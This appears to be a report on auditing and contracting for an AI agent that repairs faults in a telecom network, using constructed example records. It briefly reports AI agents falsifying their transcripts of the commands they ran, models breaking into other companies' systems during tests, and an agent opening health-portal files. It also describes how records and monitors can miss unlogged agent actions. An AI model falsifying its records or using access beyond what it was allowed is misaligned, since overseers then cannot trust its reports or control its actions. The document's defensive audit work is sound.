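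Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every in-scope change followed the policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one in-scope change broke the policy. If the violation is that something was missing, such as a grant, this verdict requires the log that should contain it to be complete for the relevant time. The claim is *supported* if each in-scope change conforms and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor reports which record was missing.

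### Why the agent log alone cannot support the claim

Imagine two versions of September. In one, the agent makes 409 changes and an engineer approves them all. In the other, it makes the same 409 and one more that nobody approved, and the harness leaves that one out. The agent log is identical in both. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two histories, *L* is the agent log that each produces, and *R* is the auditor's rule, then

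$$L(w_1) = L(w_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(L(w_1)) = R(L(w_2))$$

The rule has to return the same verdict for both months. "Supported" would be wrong for the month with the extra change, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the month without it. A sound rule never returns a wrong verdict, so it can only return "undecidable".

Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints protect only the entries that the harness wrote, so they don't help with actions it never recorded. The same applies to approvals if only the harness records the engineer's click, or if the authorization server's record omits the link.

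Contradicting the claim that every change was approved takes much less evidence than confirming it. If the routers record a change by the agent and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, every sequence of events consistent with those records includes an unapproved change, whatever else the harness omitted.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Zhao assumes that the audited party, here the harness and the team that runs it, may leave out actions it took but never records one it didn't take. The independent writers must accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party must not be able to alter or forge their records. An approval under an engineer's account must come from that engineer, an assumption that fails if colleagues share a login.

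The assumption that agents only omit information is doubtful, since some of OpenAI's agents made their transcripts show a different command from the one that ran. False transcripts matter little when a contradiction rests on the routers' records, but an inaccurate router is a bigger problem. CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* advises operators to store configurations centrally and not to trust a device as the authority on its own settings. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with its partners in December 2024, after attackers linked to China had broken into major telecom companies.

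Zhao's standard is also strict, because a sound rule must never be wrong. Professional auditors use samples and accept some risk of error, but Zhao leaves that approach aside. A vendor's log that has matched the routers for two years is some evidence, though it can't prove that this month's entries are complete. The strict standard seems right for a claim that contains the word "every". The method is untested. Zhao's worked example, about an agent that sends emails, uses constructed records, as does the one-month example below.

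### September, reconciled

Reconciliation means checking two records of the same actions against each other in both directions. Checking the routers' changes against the agent log finds changes missing from the log, and checking the log against the routers finds logged changes that never took effect. Dai and colleagues' experiments with coding harnesses are the main evidence that such a comparison exposes altered records.

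In September, the controller runs the agent's jobs under a router account that nobody else uses. The gateway doesn't yet require a grant, so it relies on the harness's report that an engineer clicked. A matching program treats a job that touches a dozen routers as one change. When a provisional change times out and the routers restore their old settings, the program counts the restoration as the end of that change, not as a new one.

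The devices show 412 changes under the agent's account, and the agent log shows 409. A matching program pairs 407 of them, leaving 5 that appear only on the devices and 2 that appear only in the log. The totals therefore differ by three, although seven entries are unmatched. If five entries had been missing from each side, the totals would have agreed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe a similar problem in a register of web addresses. Of 298 pages whose content had changed, 294 had exactly the same length as before, so comparing lengths would have missed nearly all of the changes.

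| Group | Changes | Complete records, separate account | Shared account | Grant log lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both records, with a grant | 404 | Conform | Conform | Undecidable, unless copies of the grants survive |
| In both records, with only a click | 3 | Violate the policy | Violate the policy | Undecidable |
| Only on the devices, no grant | 5 | Violate the policy | Undecidable | Undecidable |
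| Only in the agent log | 2 | Outside the claim | Outside the claim | Outside the claim |
| **September's claim** | | **Contradicted** | **Contradicted** | **Undecidable** |

For the 404 changes, the program must check that each grant meets every condition in the policy, not only that it exists.

Any one of the three clicks contradicts the claim. The records establish only that the vendor's window logged clicks under the engineers' accounts. They don't show that the engineers were careless or meant to refuse, and the engineers may have read each request and wanted it to go ahead.

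The five changes that appear only on the devices are more worrying, because the agent or its harness acted without recording it. They also contradict another common claim, that the agent log contains every action. That claim doesn't depend on the grants, so these changes would contradict it even if the grant log were lost.

If the device records are complete, the two changes that appear only in the agent log never took effect. Perhaps the controller accepted the jobs, the harness logged them as done, and the routers then rejected them. The approval claim covers only changes that took effect, so it would not apply to these two. Someone should still investigate, because a change whose router notification was lost would leave the same records, and that change might have lacked a grant. The nightly copy of the router's settings may show whether the changes took effect.

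#### A shared account

If engineers also use the agent's account for urgent repairs, any of the five changes could be an engineer's work. Showing who made them would require another record, such as the controller's job number or the address the session came from. The three clicks still contradict the claim because the agent log contains those changes. Without those three clicks, the shared account would make it unclear whether there was a violation. CISA recommends keeping local accounts on devices for emergencies only, changing the password after each use, and verifying that each use was authorised and expected. With these steps, an operator can explain an engineer's change the next morning.

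#### A lost grant log

If the authorization server loses its September log in a storage migration, the auditor can't treat a missing grant as a violation, because the lost log may have contained it. The auditor also can't tell whether the 404 good changes were authorized unless the gateway's records include a copy of each grant. Even with those copies, the auditor needs a complete log to show that nobody gave a particular grant. If the server lost only one day of the log, and two of the three clicks were on that day, the remaining click would still contradict the claim.

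An operator that loses the log therefore gets a milder verdict. Zhao wants auditors to report the loss as a separate finding from the verdict. A regulator should probably go further and treat repeated losses as seriously as violations.

An incomplete export can cause the opposite error. Suppose the server's export tool stops at 10,000 rows, cutting off the last three days of September. Every row is genuine and the file's fingerprint matches, but approved changes from those days appear to lack a grant. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that "integrity is not coverage", and want each important record to state whether the reading finished, which set of events it came from, and what was left out. Filtered searches carry the same risk. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for signed receipts, warns that a log's operator can leave out a matching entry, by accident or on purpose. It suggests downloading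 the whole log and searching it locally, or keeping the receipts in several independent logs.

#### A claim with a threshold

The operator may prefer to say that engineers approved at least 97% of the changes. September supports this, even if every open question goes against the operator. In the worst case, all five device-only changes and both log-only changes were real and unapproved:

$$\frac{404}{412 + 2} \approx 97.6\%$$

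This works only if the device records missed nothing else and the operator chose the 97% threshold before counting. The threshold also counts every change equally, so a 97% approval rate offers little reassurance if one of the three clicks moved the north's traffic onto link B at 2:12.

### A checklist of five dimensions

An auditor can use the five dimensions in *Auditable Agents*, whose authors include Zhao, to look for weaknesses before the month begins.

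| Dimension | Question | For the fault-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The log contains 407 of the 412 changes on the devices, or 98.8% |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Does it include refusals, retries and approvals? |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether it complied? | Do the records contain every field that the rules need? |
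| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Can someone trace a router's new setting back to the engineer? |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the records? | Who could have changed them, and who would notice? |

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability by how many actions a log contains and how many of the necessary fields it keeps for each. A log that lists all 412 changes an agent made would score 100% on the first measure, but close to zero on the second if each entry reads only "route changed".

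Lifecycle coverage is hard to measure, because a log with no refusals may mean that the gateway refused nothing or that it didn't record refusals. The gateway can remove this ambiguity by logging when each check starts and ends, even if the check finds no problem.

Policy checkability depends on which fields the records contain. If a rule needs a field that none of the relevant records contains, the auditor can't decide whether the agent complied, no matter how many records there are. For example, the standard router notification omits the new value, so an auditor with only these notifications can't determine, for any of the 412 changes, whether it went to the approved link.

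A field missing from the records usually makes several rules impossible to check. Suppose the operator has ten rules for route changes, and four of them depend on the destination link. If the records omit that link, the operator can't check those four rules, though it can still check a limit of three repairs per region per day. The operator should write its rules first, list the fields they need, and run one test change to see whether each field appears in the records.

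Nian and colleagues don't say what score is good enough on any dimension, and they haven't audited a deployed system from start to finish. Their framework covers only rules that a program can check, which excludes rules like "choose the least disruptive repair."

### What an auditor can recover when logs are missing

Later analysis can't recover a field that left no trace in any surviving record. Nian and colleagues add that signing an old log protects it only from then on, so someone could have edited it before it was signed.

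Research on recovering who did what has concentrated on text. In the method described in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a group slightly favours certain words as it writes, in a pattern set by a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can later work out which agent wrote which passage, even without names or logs. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent.

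Identifying the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. When the researchers removed agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, their method identified the responsible agent in about 21% to 24% of cases, compared with at most about 4% without the hidden pattern and 33% to 54% with the names left in. The method therefore recovers some of the missing information, but an auditor who relied on it would usually blame the wrong agent.

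The method also needs cooperation in advance, because every agent must add the pattern while writing. The paper doesn't cover attackers who try to remove or forge the pattern, and heavy rewriting gradually erases it. A network operator might be able to use the method to tell which of several agents wrote a misleading trouble ticket, but it can't show which agent changed a route, because a router setting contains no prose.

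The operator's ordinary records are more promising for route changes. The auditor can often use the nightly copies of the settings, the controller's job list and the gateway's requests to work out what changed and roughly when, but probably not why.

### Who should reconcile, and how often

The agent made about 14 changes a day in September, so a program can easily compare the records every 15 minutes, with a short delay for late entries. Only ten changes that month, an average of one every three days, needed a person's attention. Seven had no matching record, and three had only a click.

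If the operator compared the records only at the end of the month, it would discover a violation about 15 days late on average. An agent that had found a way around the gateway could make roughly 200 more changes in that time. The evidence needed to explain a mismatch also disappears, since the model provider may delete its copies within weeks and the engineer on call will forget the details. Someone should look at each mismatch within a day and record the cause, so that the monthly verdict is mostly a summary of causes already recorded.

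The UK government's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* requires providers, at a minimum, to record all access to security-critical functions, keep the data for at least 13 months, and be able to produce immediate alerts for all manual changes to those functions. An operator might read "manual" as exempting the agent's changes from the alerts, and an engineer working under the agent's account would then trigger no alert either. Alerting on every change that has no matching request avoids having to decide which changes are manual. A revision, the UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), went before Parliament on 3 June 2026, and either House had 40 days to reject it.

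The people who reconcile the records should not be those who run the agent or approve its changes. In a large operator, the security or internal audit team could do it. The vendor would supply its log but not run the comparison. The UK code supports this separation: under it, administrators who don't maintain the audit systems should not be able to view or affect the stored logs.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit three grades for independence, each from 0 to 3, based on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI shares components with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, an audit by an outside firm that the operator pays gets a 2 for control. If the firm uses an ordinary program to compare the records, the audit gets a 3 for shared components. But if the firm relies on a log that the vendor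 could edit, the audit gets a 1 for evidence and therefore a 1 overall.

The grades also warn against having a language model check the agent. A model from the same family as the agent's is likely to share its blind spots, and hiring more of them helps little. If *n* reviewers have a correlation of ρ between their mistakes, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers count as about 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than two. The real correlation for network logs is unknown, but matching 412 changes doesn't require a language model anyway. One could still help an engineer to think of reasons for a mismatch.

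A regulator auditing the operator itself should check the records against the copies held by an outside party, because the operator controls the other records.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

A sudden drop in log entries deserves as much attention as a sudden rise. The UK government tells providers to watch for gaps and abrupt decreases, and to raise an alarm if logging stops, pauses or fails. An agent that makes about 14 changes a day could have a quiet day with no entries, so the program should compare the agent log with the number of open faults. Three open faults in the north and no log entries would be suspicious.

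Months without a mismatch can also mean that the matching program has stopped reading one of its inputs, or that someone has added so many exceptions that nothing counts as a mismatch any more. To test this, an engineer can use an emergency account once a month to edit a harmless setting, such as the text description of a port, without telling the team that reconciles the records. If nobody has asked about the edit by the next day, the clean results are weak evidence that the records match.

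Changes in how the program matches log entries can reveal problems. If it used to pair entries within five seconds of each other and now needs a two-minute window, the companies' clocks have drifted apart or a log is arriving late. If it matches more and more pairs by time alone, some component has stopped passing on the trace identifier. When several changes occur in the same minute, the program may then pair the wrong entries and hide a missing one.

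A verdict of "undecidable" is acceptable once, as long as the operator fixes the gap that caused it. After September, the operator should make the gateway refuse any route change without a valid grant, and find out how five changes reached the routers without appearing in the agent log. If October's audit is undecidable because the same field is missing or the same log was lost, the operator has not acted on September's findings.

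## Accountability when the agent or the network is outsourced

The files that would explain September's five unlogged changes are probably on the vendor's servers. If the contract doesn't entitle the operator to those files, the vendor can refuse to hand them over, and the regulator will still expect the operator to account for the changes.

### The work, the evidence and the duty

When an operator outsources the running of an agent, the contract usually describes the work in detail. The evidence of what the agent did tends to move to the supplier as well, without anyone deciding that it should, because the program that does the work also writes the log. The legal duty to customers and regulators mostly stays with the operator, since it comes from a licence or a statute that a private contract can't change.

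| | Operator runs agent and controller | Vendor's agent, operator's gateway | Vendor runs both as a service | Cloud company hosts agent and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Operator | Shared | Vendor | Shared |
| Evidence of why the agent acted | Operator | Vendor | Vendor | Cloud company |
| Evidence of what changed | Operator | Operator | Vendor, except for the routers' own records | Operator |
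| Duty to customers | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |

Suppose the operator in the invented case buys fault repair as a managed service, and the vendor runs both the agent and the controller. The route change at 2:12 overloads link B, and the old settings return at 2:22. That morning, the regulator asks why the traffic moved, who approved the change and whether it could happen again that night.

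The operator remains fully accountable for the change, but the vendor holds most of the evidence. The operator's routers recorded the new settings and the controller's account, which don't show why the change was made, who approved it or whether it could happen again. The reason is in the vendor's harness, the approval is in the vendor's ticket system, and the chance of a repeat depends on a model version that the operator has never heard of. The contract entitles the operator to a monthly service report, and this month's will state that the vendor resolved a fault in ten minutes.

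Soldani and colleagues suggest dividing ownership by layer to avoid this. The operator would own the software that sets and enforces policy, along with its telemetry and audit data. It would then keep the record of what the agent did, even if it licensed the underlying AI model and bought hardware and generic cloud services as commodities. This proposal comes from a company that already runs most of its network as its own software. Owning the policy software would be much more expensive for an operator with older systems.

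*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem for agents that interact with each other. It distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. At each step, the organisation that deployed the agent can apply fewer of the controls itself. For example, if the vendor's repair agent negotiates with the operator's planning agent, neither company can correct both agents.

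Australia's industry department funded that work, which makes it one of the more official 2026 texts on agents that cross company boundaries. But it isn't specific to critical infrastructure, and it doesn't commit the government to anything. It also leaves out cases in which people break the rules they agreed to, such as a vendor withholding its logs. For those cases, an operator has to look to law and contract.

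### When a network agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act uses the definition of that infrastructure in an EU directive on critical entities, which includes providers of public telecom networks. The fault-repair agent therefore works on critical digital infrastructure, but it may not be a safety component.

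Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, service efficiency or performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

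The wording supports two readings. The vendor can argue that its agent is automation because it restores service faster. A regulator can reply that the agent's failure endangers people, because a bad reroute may cut off emergency calls.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) favour the vendor. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft's test for AI in infrastructure is whether it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity by controlling risks that could lead to physical harm or damage. A system that controls fire alarms in a data centre would meet this test, but an agent that moves traffic between two working links probably wouldn't. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the draft as a "narrow gateway".

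The regulator still has an argument, though. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, AI in regulated products can be classified as high-risk because its failure would be dangerous, whatever the maker intended. One of the draft's examples is software that operates lift doors. It is unclear how far that reasoning applies to networks. The draft, which dates from May, isn't binding and predates the amended definition. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

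The fault-repair agent is probably not high-risk today. An agent sold specifically to keep emergency calls connected during a failure comes much closer to being high-risk, because its purpose is to protect people.

The companies involved can't easily avoid the high-risk category. Under the draft, a system stays in it even if an engineer approves each change, or if the terms forbid high-risk uses but the vendor's brochure promotes them. The Act lets a provider exempt a system that only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. That exemption might cover an agent that sorts alarms for an engineer, but it is hard to see how it could cover one that changes routes.

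Under the Act, an operator can also count as a system's provider if it buys an ordinary repair agent and reassigns it to a high-risk purpose, such as protecting emergency calls. The operator then takes on the maker's duties, even though it didn't write the software.

#### The start dates

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A network agent would normally fall under the earlier date.

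A private operator's agent that is already in use when the duties take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Suppose the repair agent goes live in November 2027 and the vendor replaces its model in March 2028. If the new model is a significant design change, the duties apply from then on. The operator can't assess whether it is unless the vendor tells it about the replacement.

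The high-risk category may also grow. In May 2026, the Commission reviewed the list of high-risk uses and noted proposals to widen the infrastructure entry to systems integral to reliability and continuity. That description fits the fault-repair agent almost exactly. The Commission considered it too early to amend the list, but it has to repeat the review every year. An operator signing a five-year contract in 2026 should therefore ask for records that would satisfy the high-risk rules, even if those rules don't cover its agent yet.

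### Logs "under their control"

If the agent is high-risk, Article 12 requires it to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Zhao observes that this requirement doesn't specify which records would show whether a particular claim is true, such as "an engineer approves every change".

Articles 19 and 26 of the Act place nearly identical logging duties on a system's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it under its own authority. In the invented case, the vendor is the provider and the operator is the deployer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduce the two duties. Each party must keep the logs that the system generates automatically for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national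 law, especially on personal data, can set a different period.

Both articles limit the duty to logs "under their control". For a hosted agent, this phrase decides almost everything.

| Record of the route change | Who controls it | Who must keep it under Articles 19 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log on the vendor's servers | Vendor | Vendor |
| Copy that the vendor sends to the operator | Operator | Operator |
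| Model's requests and replies at the cloud company | Cloud company | Possibly nobody |
| Gateway and controller logs | Operator | Possibly nobody, since the AI system didn't generate them |

The Act doesn't define control. Suppose the vendor gives the operator a web console that displays the last 30 days of the agent log. The operator can read an entry but can't stop the vendor from deleting it, so on a narrow reading the operator doesn't control the log and has no duty to keep it. On a broader reading, an operator with a contractual right to demand a copy does have control, and it would breach Article 26 by letting that right lapse.

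Under the narrow reading, an operator benefits from arranging to receive as little information as possible. But Article 26 also requires it to monitor the agent, suspend it if its use may present a risk, report serious incidents immediately and cooperate with the authorities. It would struggle to do any of this with only a monthly service report. It must also assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of this oversight. Real evidence would identify the reviewer, what that person may decide, when they should intervene, and what happened when the system went wrong.

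With a managed service, it can be unclear which company is the deployer. If the vendor runs the agent on its own controller, the vendor may be using it "under its authority", which would make it the deployer as well as the provider. The operator would then have no duties under Article 26. But if the operator sets the policy that the agent follows, one could also argue that the operator is the deployer. The two companies should agree in the contract which of them is the deployer, although that agreement doesn't bind a regulator.

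The cloud company's copies are the hardest to reach. Article 25 of the Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers that covers the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus added breaches of this requirement to the offences that carry the Act's larger fines. That gives the vendor leverage over the cloud company, but the operator isn't a party to their agreement and gets access only if its own contract with the vendor provides for it.

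The six-month minimum for keeping records is also short. For an outage on 1 September, it ends on 1 March, but a court case may start a year after the outage. For AI systems it supervises, the Commission's AI Office can order a company to retain data needed for an assessment, but the order can't recover data the company has already deleted. The contract should therefore stop all deletion as soon as either company reports an incident.

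### Duties in telecom, cybersecurity and finance law

#### NIS2

The EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states implement through their own laws, applies to telecom operators whether or not their agents are high-risk. It counts a loss of availability as an incident, so an outage can qualify whether an agent caused it by accident or an attacker caused it deliberately. An operator's managers must approve and oversee its security measures, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable if the operator breaks these rules.

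The measures must cover supply chain security, including the weaknesses of each direct supplier. The agent vendor is a direct supplier, but the cloud company that runs the vendor's model usually isn't. A fault at the cloud company can also reach the network, so the operator has to cover that risk through its contract with the vendor.

If the incident is significant, the operator has 24 hours from becoming aware of it to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due a month after the notification. If the engineer on call recognises an outage at 2:20 on a Tuesday, the early warning is due by 2:20 on Wednesday, and it has to indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act. Planting a sentence in a trouble ticket would be a malicious act, but only the vendor's agent log shows what the model read, so an operator that can't get the log by Tuesday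 evening has to guess whether that happened.

#### UK rules on outside administrators

The UK's telecoms security rules also leave the duty with the network provider. The provider must reduce the risks that its suppliers create, bind those suppliers by contract, and have a written plan for keeping the network running if a supplier stops providing its service. The rules also require access records to be kept for at least 13 months, more than twice the AI Act's six-month minimum.

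The UK government's code of practice adds rules for third-party administrators, meaning outside companies that manage a provider's network equipment. They should connect through a mediation point that the provider owns and operates, and should not routinely connect to the equipment directly. A vendor whose agent changes routes does the same job as those companies, and a gateway run by the operator fits the code's description of a mediation point well. If a managed service lets the vendor's controller log in to the routers directly, the operator would have more to justify. The code is guidance rather than law, but the regulator, Ofcom, takes it into account.

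#### A comparison from finance

DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, doesn't govern telecom operators, but it deals much more directly with who stays responsible after outsourcing. Under Article 28, a bank that buys computing services remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations. Article 30 lists what the contract must contain. The supplier has to help during an incident, free of charge or at a price fixed beforehand. For services that support critical functions, the contract must also let the bank and its supervisor inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents, and it must require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition if the bank leaves.

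Cloud companies have had to offer such terms to banks since January 2025, so a telecom operator can reasonably ask for the same ones.

### Terms to put in the contract

The periods below are suggestions that fit the reporting deadlines above.

| Term | What to agree | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | The vendor sends the full agent log within 15 minutes of each action and keeps its own copy for 13 months | The operator gets a summary without the refused and failed attempts |
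| Named writers | A schedule lists each record, the program that writes it and the company that controls it | Each company assumes that the other one logged the approval |
| Notice of changes | Two weeks' notice of a new model, prompt or tool, and same-day notice of an urgent fix | The agent starts to prefer rerouting over restarting, and nobody knows why |
| Incident deadlines | First notice within an hour, all relevant logs within 12 hours, a written explanation within 48 | The operator reports to its regulator without knowing whether an attacker was involved |
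| Subcontractors | The vendor names them and binds each to the same record and incident terms | The cloud company deletes the model's replies before anyone asks for them |
| Audit rights | The operator, its auditor and its regulator may inspect the systems and copy records | The operator has to take the vendor's word that its log is complete |
| Exit | The vendor hands over the logs and repair history, and keeps the service running for an agreed period | The operator either stays with a vendor it distrusts or loses the history |

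Suppliers' combined incident response times have to fit within the operator's own deadline. If the cloud company has 48 hours to answer the vendor, and the vendor then has another 48 to answer the operator, the operator may wait 96 hours. It would then miss its own 72-hour deadline by a day, even though both suppliers met theirs.

Vendors will resist the notice-of-changes term most, because they may update a prompt several times a week. A reasonable compromise is to require advance notice only for changes to the model, the list of tools and what a tool does. For prompt changes, the vendor can instead record the prompt's version number in each log entry. An auditor can then see, for example, that the agent's behaviour changed the day after its prompt did, and the operator doesn't have to read every draft.

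Wu doubts that contracts can enforce accountability across several suppliers, and for some terms that doubt is justified. An operator notices within minutes if the log stops arriving, but may never notice that the vendor replaced the model without telling the operator, or that a subcontractor hired its own subcontractor. Terms that can be breached unnoticed need an accompanying test, such as the weekly rerun of test faults.

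The operator should also test the contract's terms for providing records before an outage occurs. It can pick an uneventful night, ask the vendor for everything the agent did between two and three o'clock, and time the response. If the records take nine days to arrive, the operator can't rely on a 12-hour deadline in the contract.

To make the other clauses more effective, the contract could also say that if a company can't produce a record the schedule assigns to it, both companies will treat the other company's record as correct. For example, the vendor would lose a dispute about the spare capacity on link B if its log for 2:12 were missing. The rule has to bind the operator too, or the vendor will have good reason to refuse it. It shouldn't apply if the fault itself destroyed the record even though the company had kept a second copy as agreed.

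A small operator may not get all of these terms from a large cloud company. If so, it should insist first on raw records, since the other terms are hard to use without them. It can also limit what the agent may do, because it needs far less evidence about an agent that can only restart session managers than about one that can reroute a region's traffic.

### Who pays for the outage

Records establish who did what, but Zhao argues that they can't settle who is legally responsible. The main positions on responsibility lead to different answers for the same outage. This comparison assumes that the vendor's agent works through the operator's gateway, which let the approved change through without checking capacity. The two companies' records still differ on whether link B had 40 or 10 gigabits to spare. The north had poor service for about ten minutes.

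#### It depends on the circumstances

Nokia and Ericsson told Fierce Network that liability depends on the design of the deployment, the commercial agreements, the authority granted to the agent, the applicable law and the facts of the incident. In this outage, the design made the operator's gateway the last check before the controller, and the agent's authority covered the exact change that ran. Both points count against the operator. The facts count against the vendor if its harness used an old counter reading, but the two records disagree on whether it did.

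The answer "it depends" is hard to fault as a description of how a court would proceed, but it is much less useful to an operator in daily work. It also suits equipment makers, who avoid committing themselves. Of the five factors, only the facts of the incident are unknown before the agent starts. The companies can settle the design, the contract and the agent's authority beforehand, and they can choose the law that governs their contract, so they have a reason to negotiate early.

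#### Roles assigned in advance

The contract could make the vendor responsible for the accuracy of the information its harness gives the model, the operator responsible for its own limits and approvals, and the cloud company responsible for unannounced changes to the model. For this outage, the vendor would be at fault if the harness supplied the wrong number, the operator would be at fault for having no capacity check, and the cloud company would owe nothing.

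Both companies failed, and either one could have prevented the outage on its own. The contract needs a rule for dividing responsibility in such cases, such as an equal split unless the records support another one. It also needs to cover causes that nobody listed. Wu points out that responsibility for an outcome can be spread across agents, models and the people who approve their actions. If each component worked as agreed but the combination still failed, no assigned role covers the failure.

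A cap on the vendor's liability can matter more than any of these rules. If *s* is the vendor's share of the fault, *L* the operator's loss and *C* the cap, the operator recovers

$$\min(s \times L,\; C)$$

Suppose the outage costs the operator €2 million and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, €300,000, or 15% of the loss. If the vendor's share of the blame exceeds 15%, the operator recovers €300,000 whether that share is 20% or 100%. An operator that wants to limit its losses should therefore negotiate the cap, or buy insurance, before it negotiates the list of roles.

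#### Whoever runs the orchestration layer

Another approach is to hold the company that runs the orchestration layer responsible. This layer is the software that coordinates agents and turns their requests into actions. The company that runs it is often best placed to prevent harm, and customers would have one company to pursue.

The rule is easy to apply to a managed service, where the vendor runs both the agent and the controller and therefore pays. It is harder to apply to the arrangement tested here, because the vendor's harness determines which tool the agent calls next, while the operator's gateway and controller determine what happens to the call. Each company could claim that the other's program is the orchestration layer.

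The rule also has the awkward side effect that an operator that installs a gateway takes on liability it would have avoided by leaving everything to the vendor. The effect is limited because the regulator will pursue the operator anyway, as the Australian regulator pursued Optus after an outage that began with Nokia's work. The added liability could still influence a finance department comparing two contracts.

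For the repair agent, assigning roles in advance works best, provided that each company's role matches what it controls. Each company is then responsible for its own failure, whether that was allowing a route change it could have refused or supplying the wrong number. The equal split covers outages in which both failed, and the rule on missing records covers disputes like the one over 40 and 10 gigabits. Customers and regulators don't have to wait for the companies to settle this, because the operator is accountable to them first and can recover the vendor's share later.

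### When the affected party has no contract

These terms bind only the companies that signed them, but an agent can also harm someone who never agreed to them. Two cases from outside telecom show what happens to the evidence when it does.

In tests run with Irregular, a contractor that examines the security of AI models, models from Meta and Google reportedly entered other companies' systems. The records of such a test are split among companies that don't all know each other. Whoever hosts the model has its requests and replies, and whoever runs the test environment has the harness log and the network settings. The company whose systems the model entered has only its own access logs, which may contain an unfamiliar address but nothing about a model or a test.

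That company can't explain the intrusion from its own records alone, and it has no contract that entitles it to the others. The agreement between the developer and the contractor may settle which of them pays without requiring either to tell the victim what happened. The developer shouldn't be able to escape accountability by blaming the contractor, because it chose to have its model tested and could have set conditions for the test network. If the contractor ran that network, it is the more obvious party to answer for the connection that let the model out.

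The other case concerns a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent reportedly opened files there in June 2026, and the Australian government was told in September, 63 to 121 days later. If the portal kept its access logs for only 60 days, its part of the evidence was gone before the government was told. Logs kept for six months would still have been available.

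The date of the warning doesn't establish when OpenAI learned of the episode. If it knew in June, it failed to notify the government promptly, and a legal deadline would help. If it found the episode only later, while searching old agent logs, a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware would have changed little, and the remedy is to compare the logs sooner. Telling the government about the files doesn't amount to accepting responsibility for any harm to the patients they concern. The government owes those patients an explanation either way, and it depends on OpenAI to explain the agent's part.

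A telecom operator could be on either side of such a case. Its repair agent might log in to a neighbouring operator's equipment through a shared link, or another company's agent might log in to its own. For the first case, its contract should require the vendor to report any contact with outside systems within an hour, the same deadline as for an outage, and to preserve the logs for the affected company. For the second, the operator needs access records that go back far enough to cover the incident even if the warning comes late, and a published contact address that staff monitor at night.
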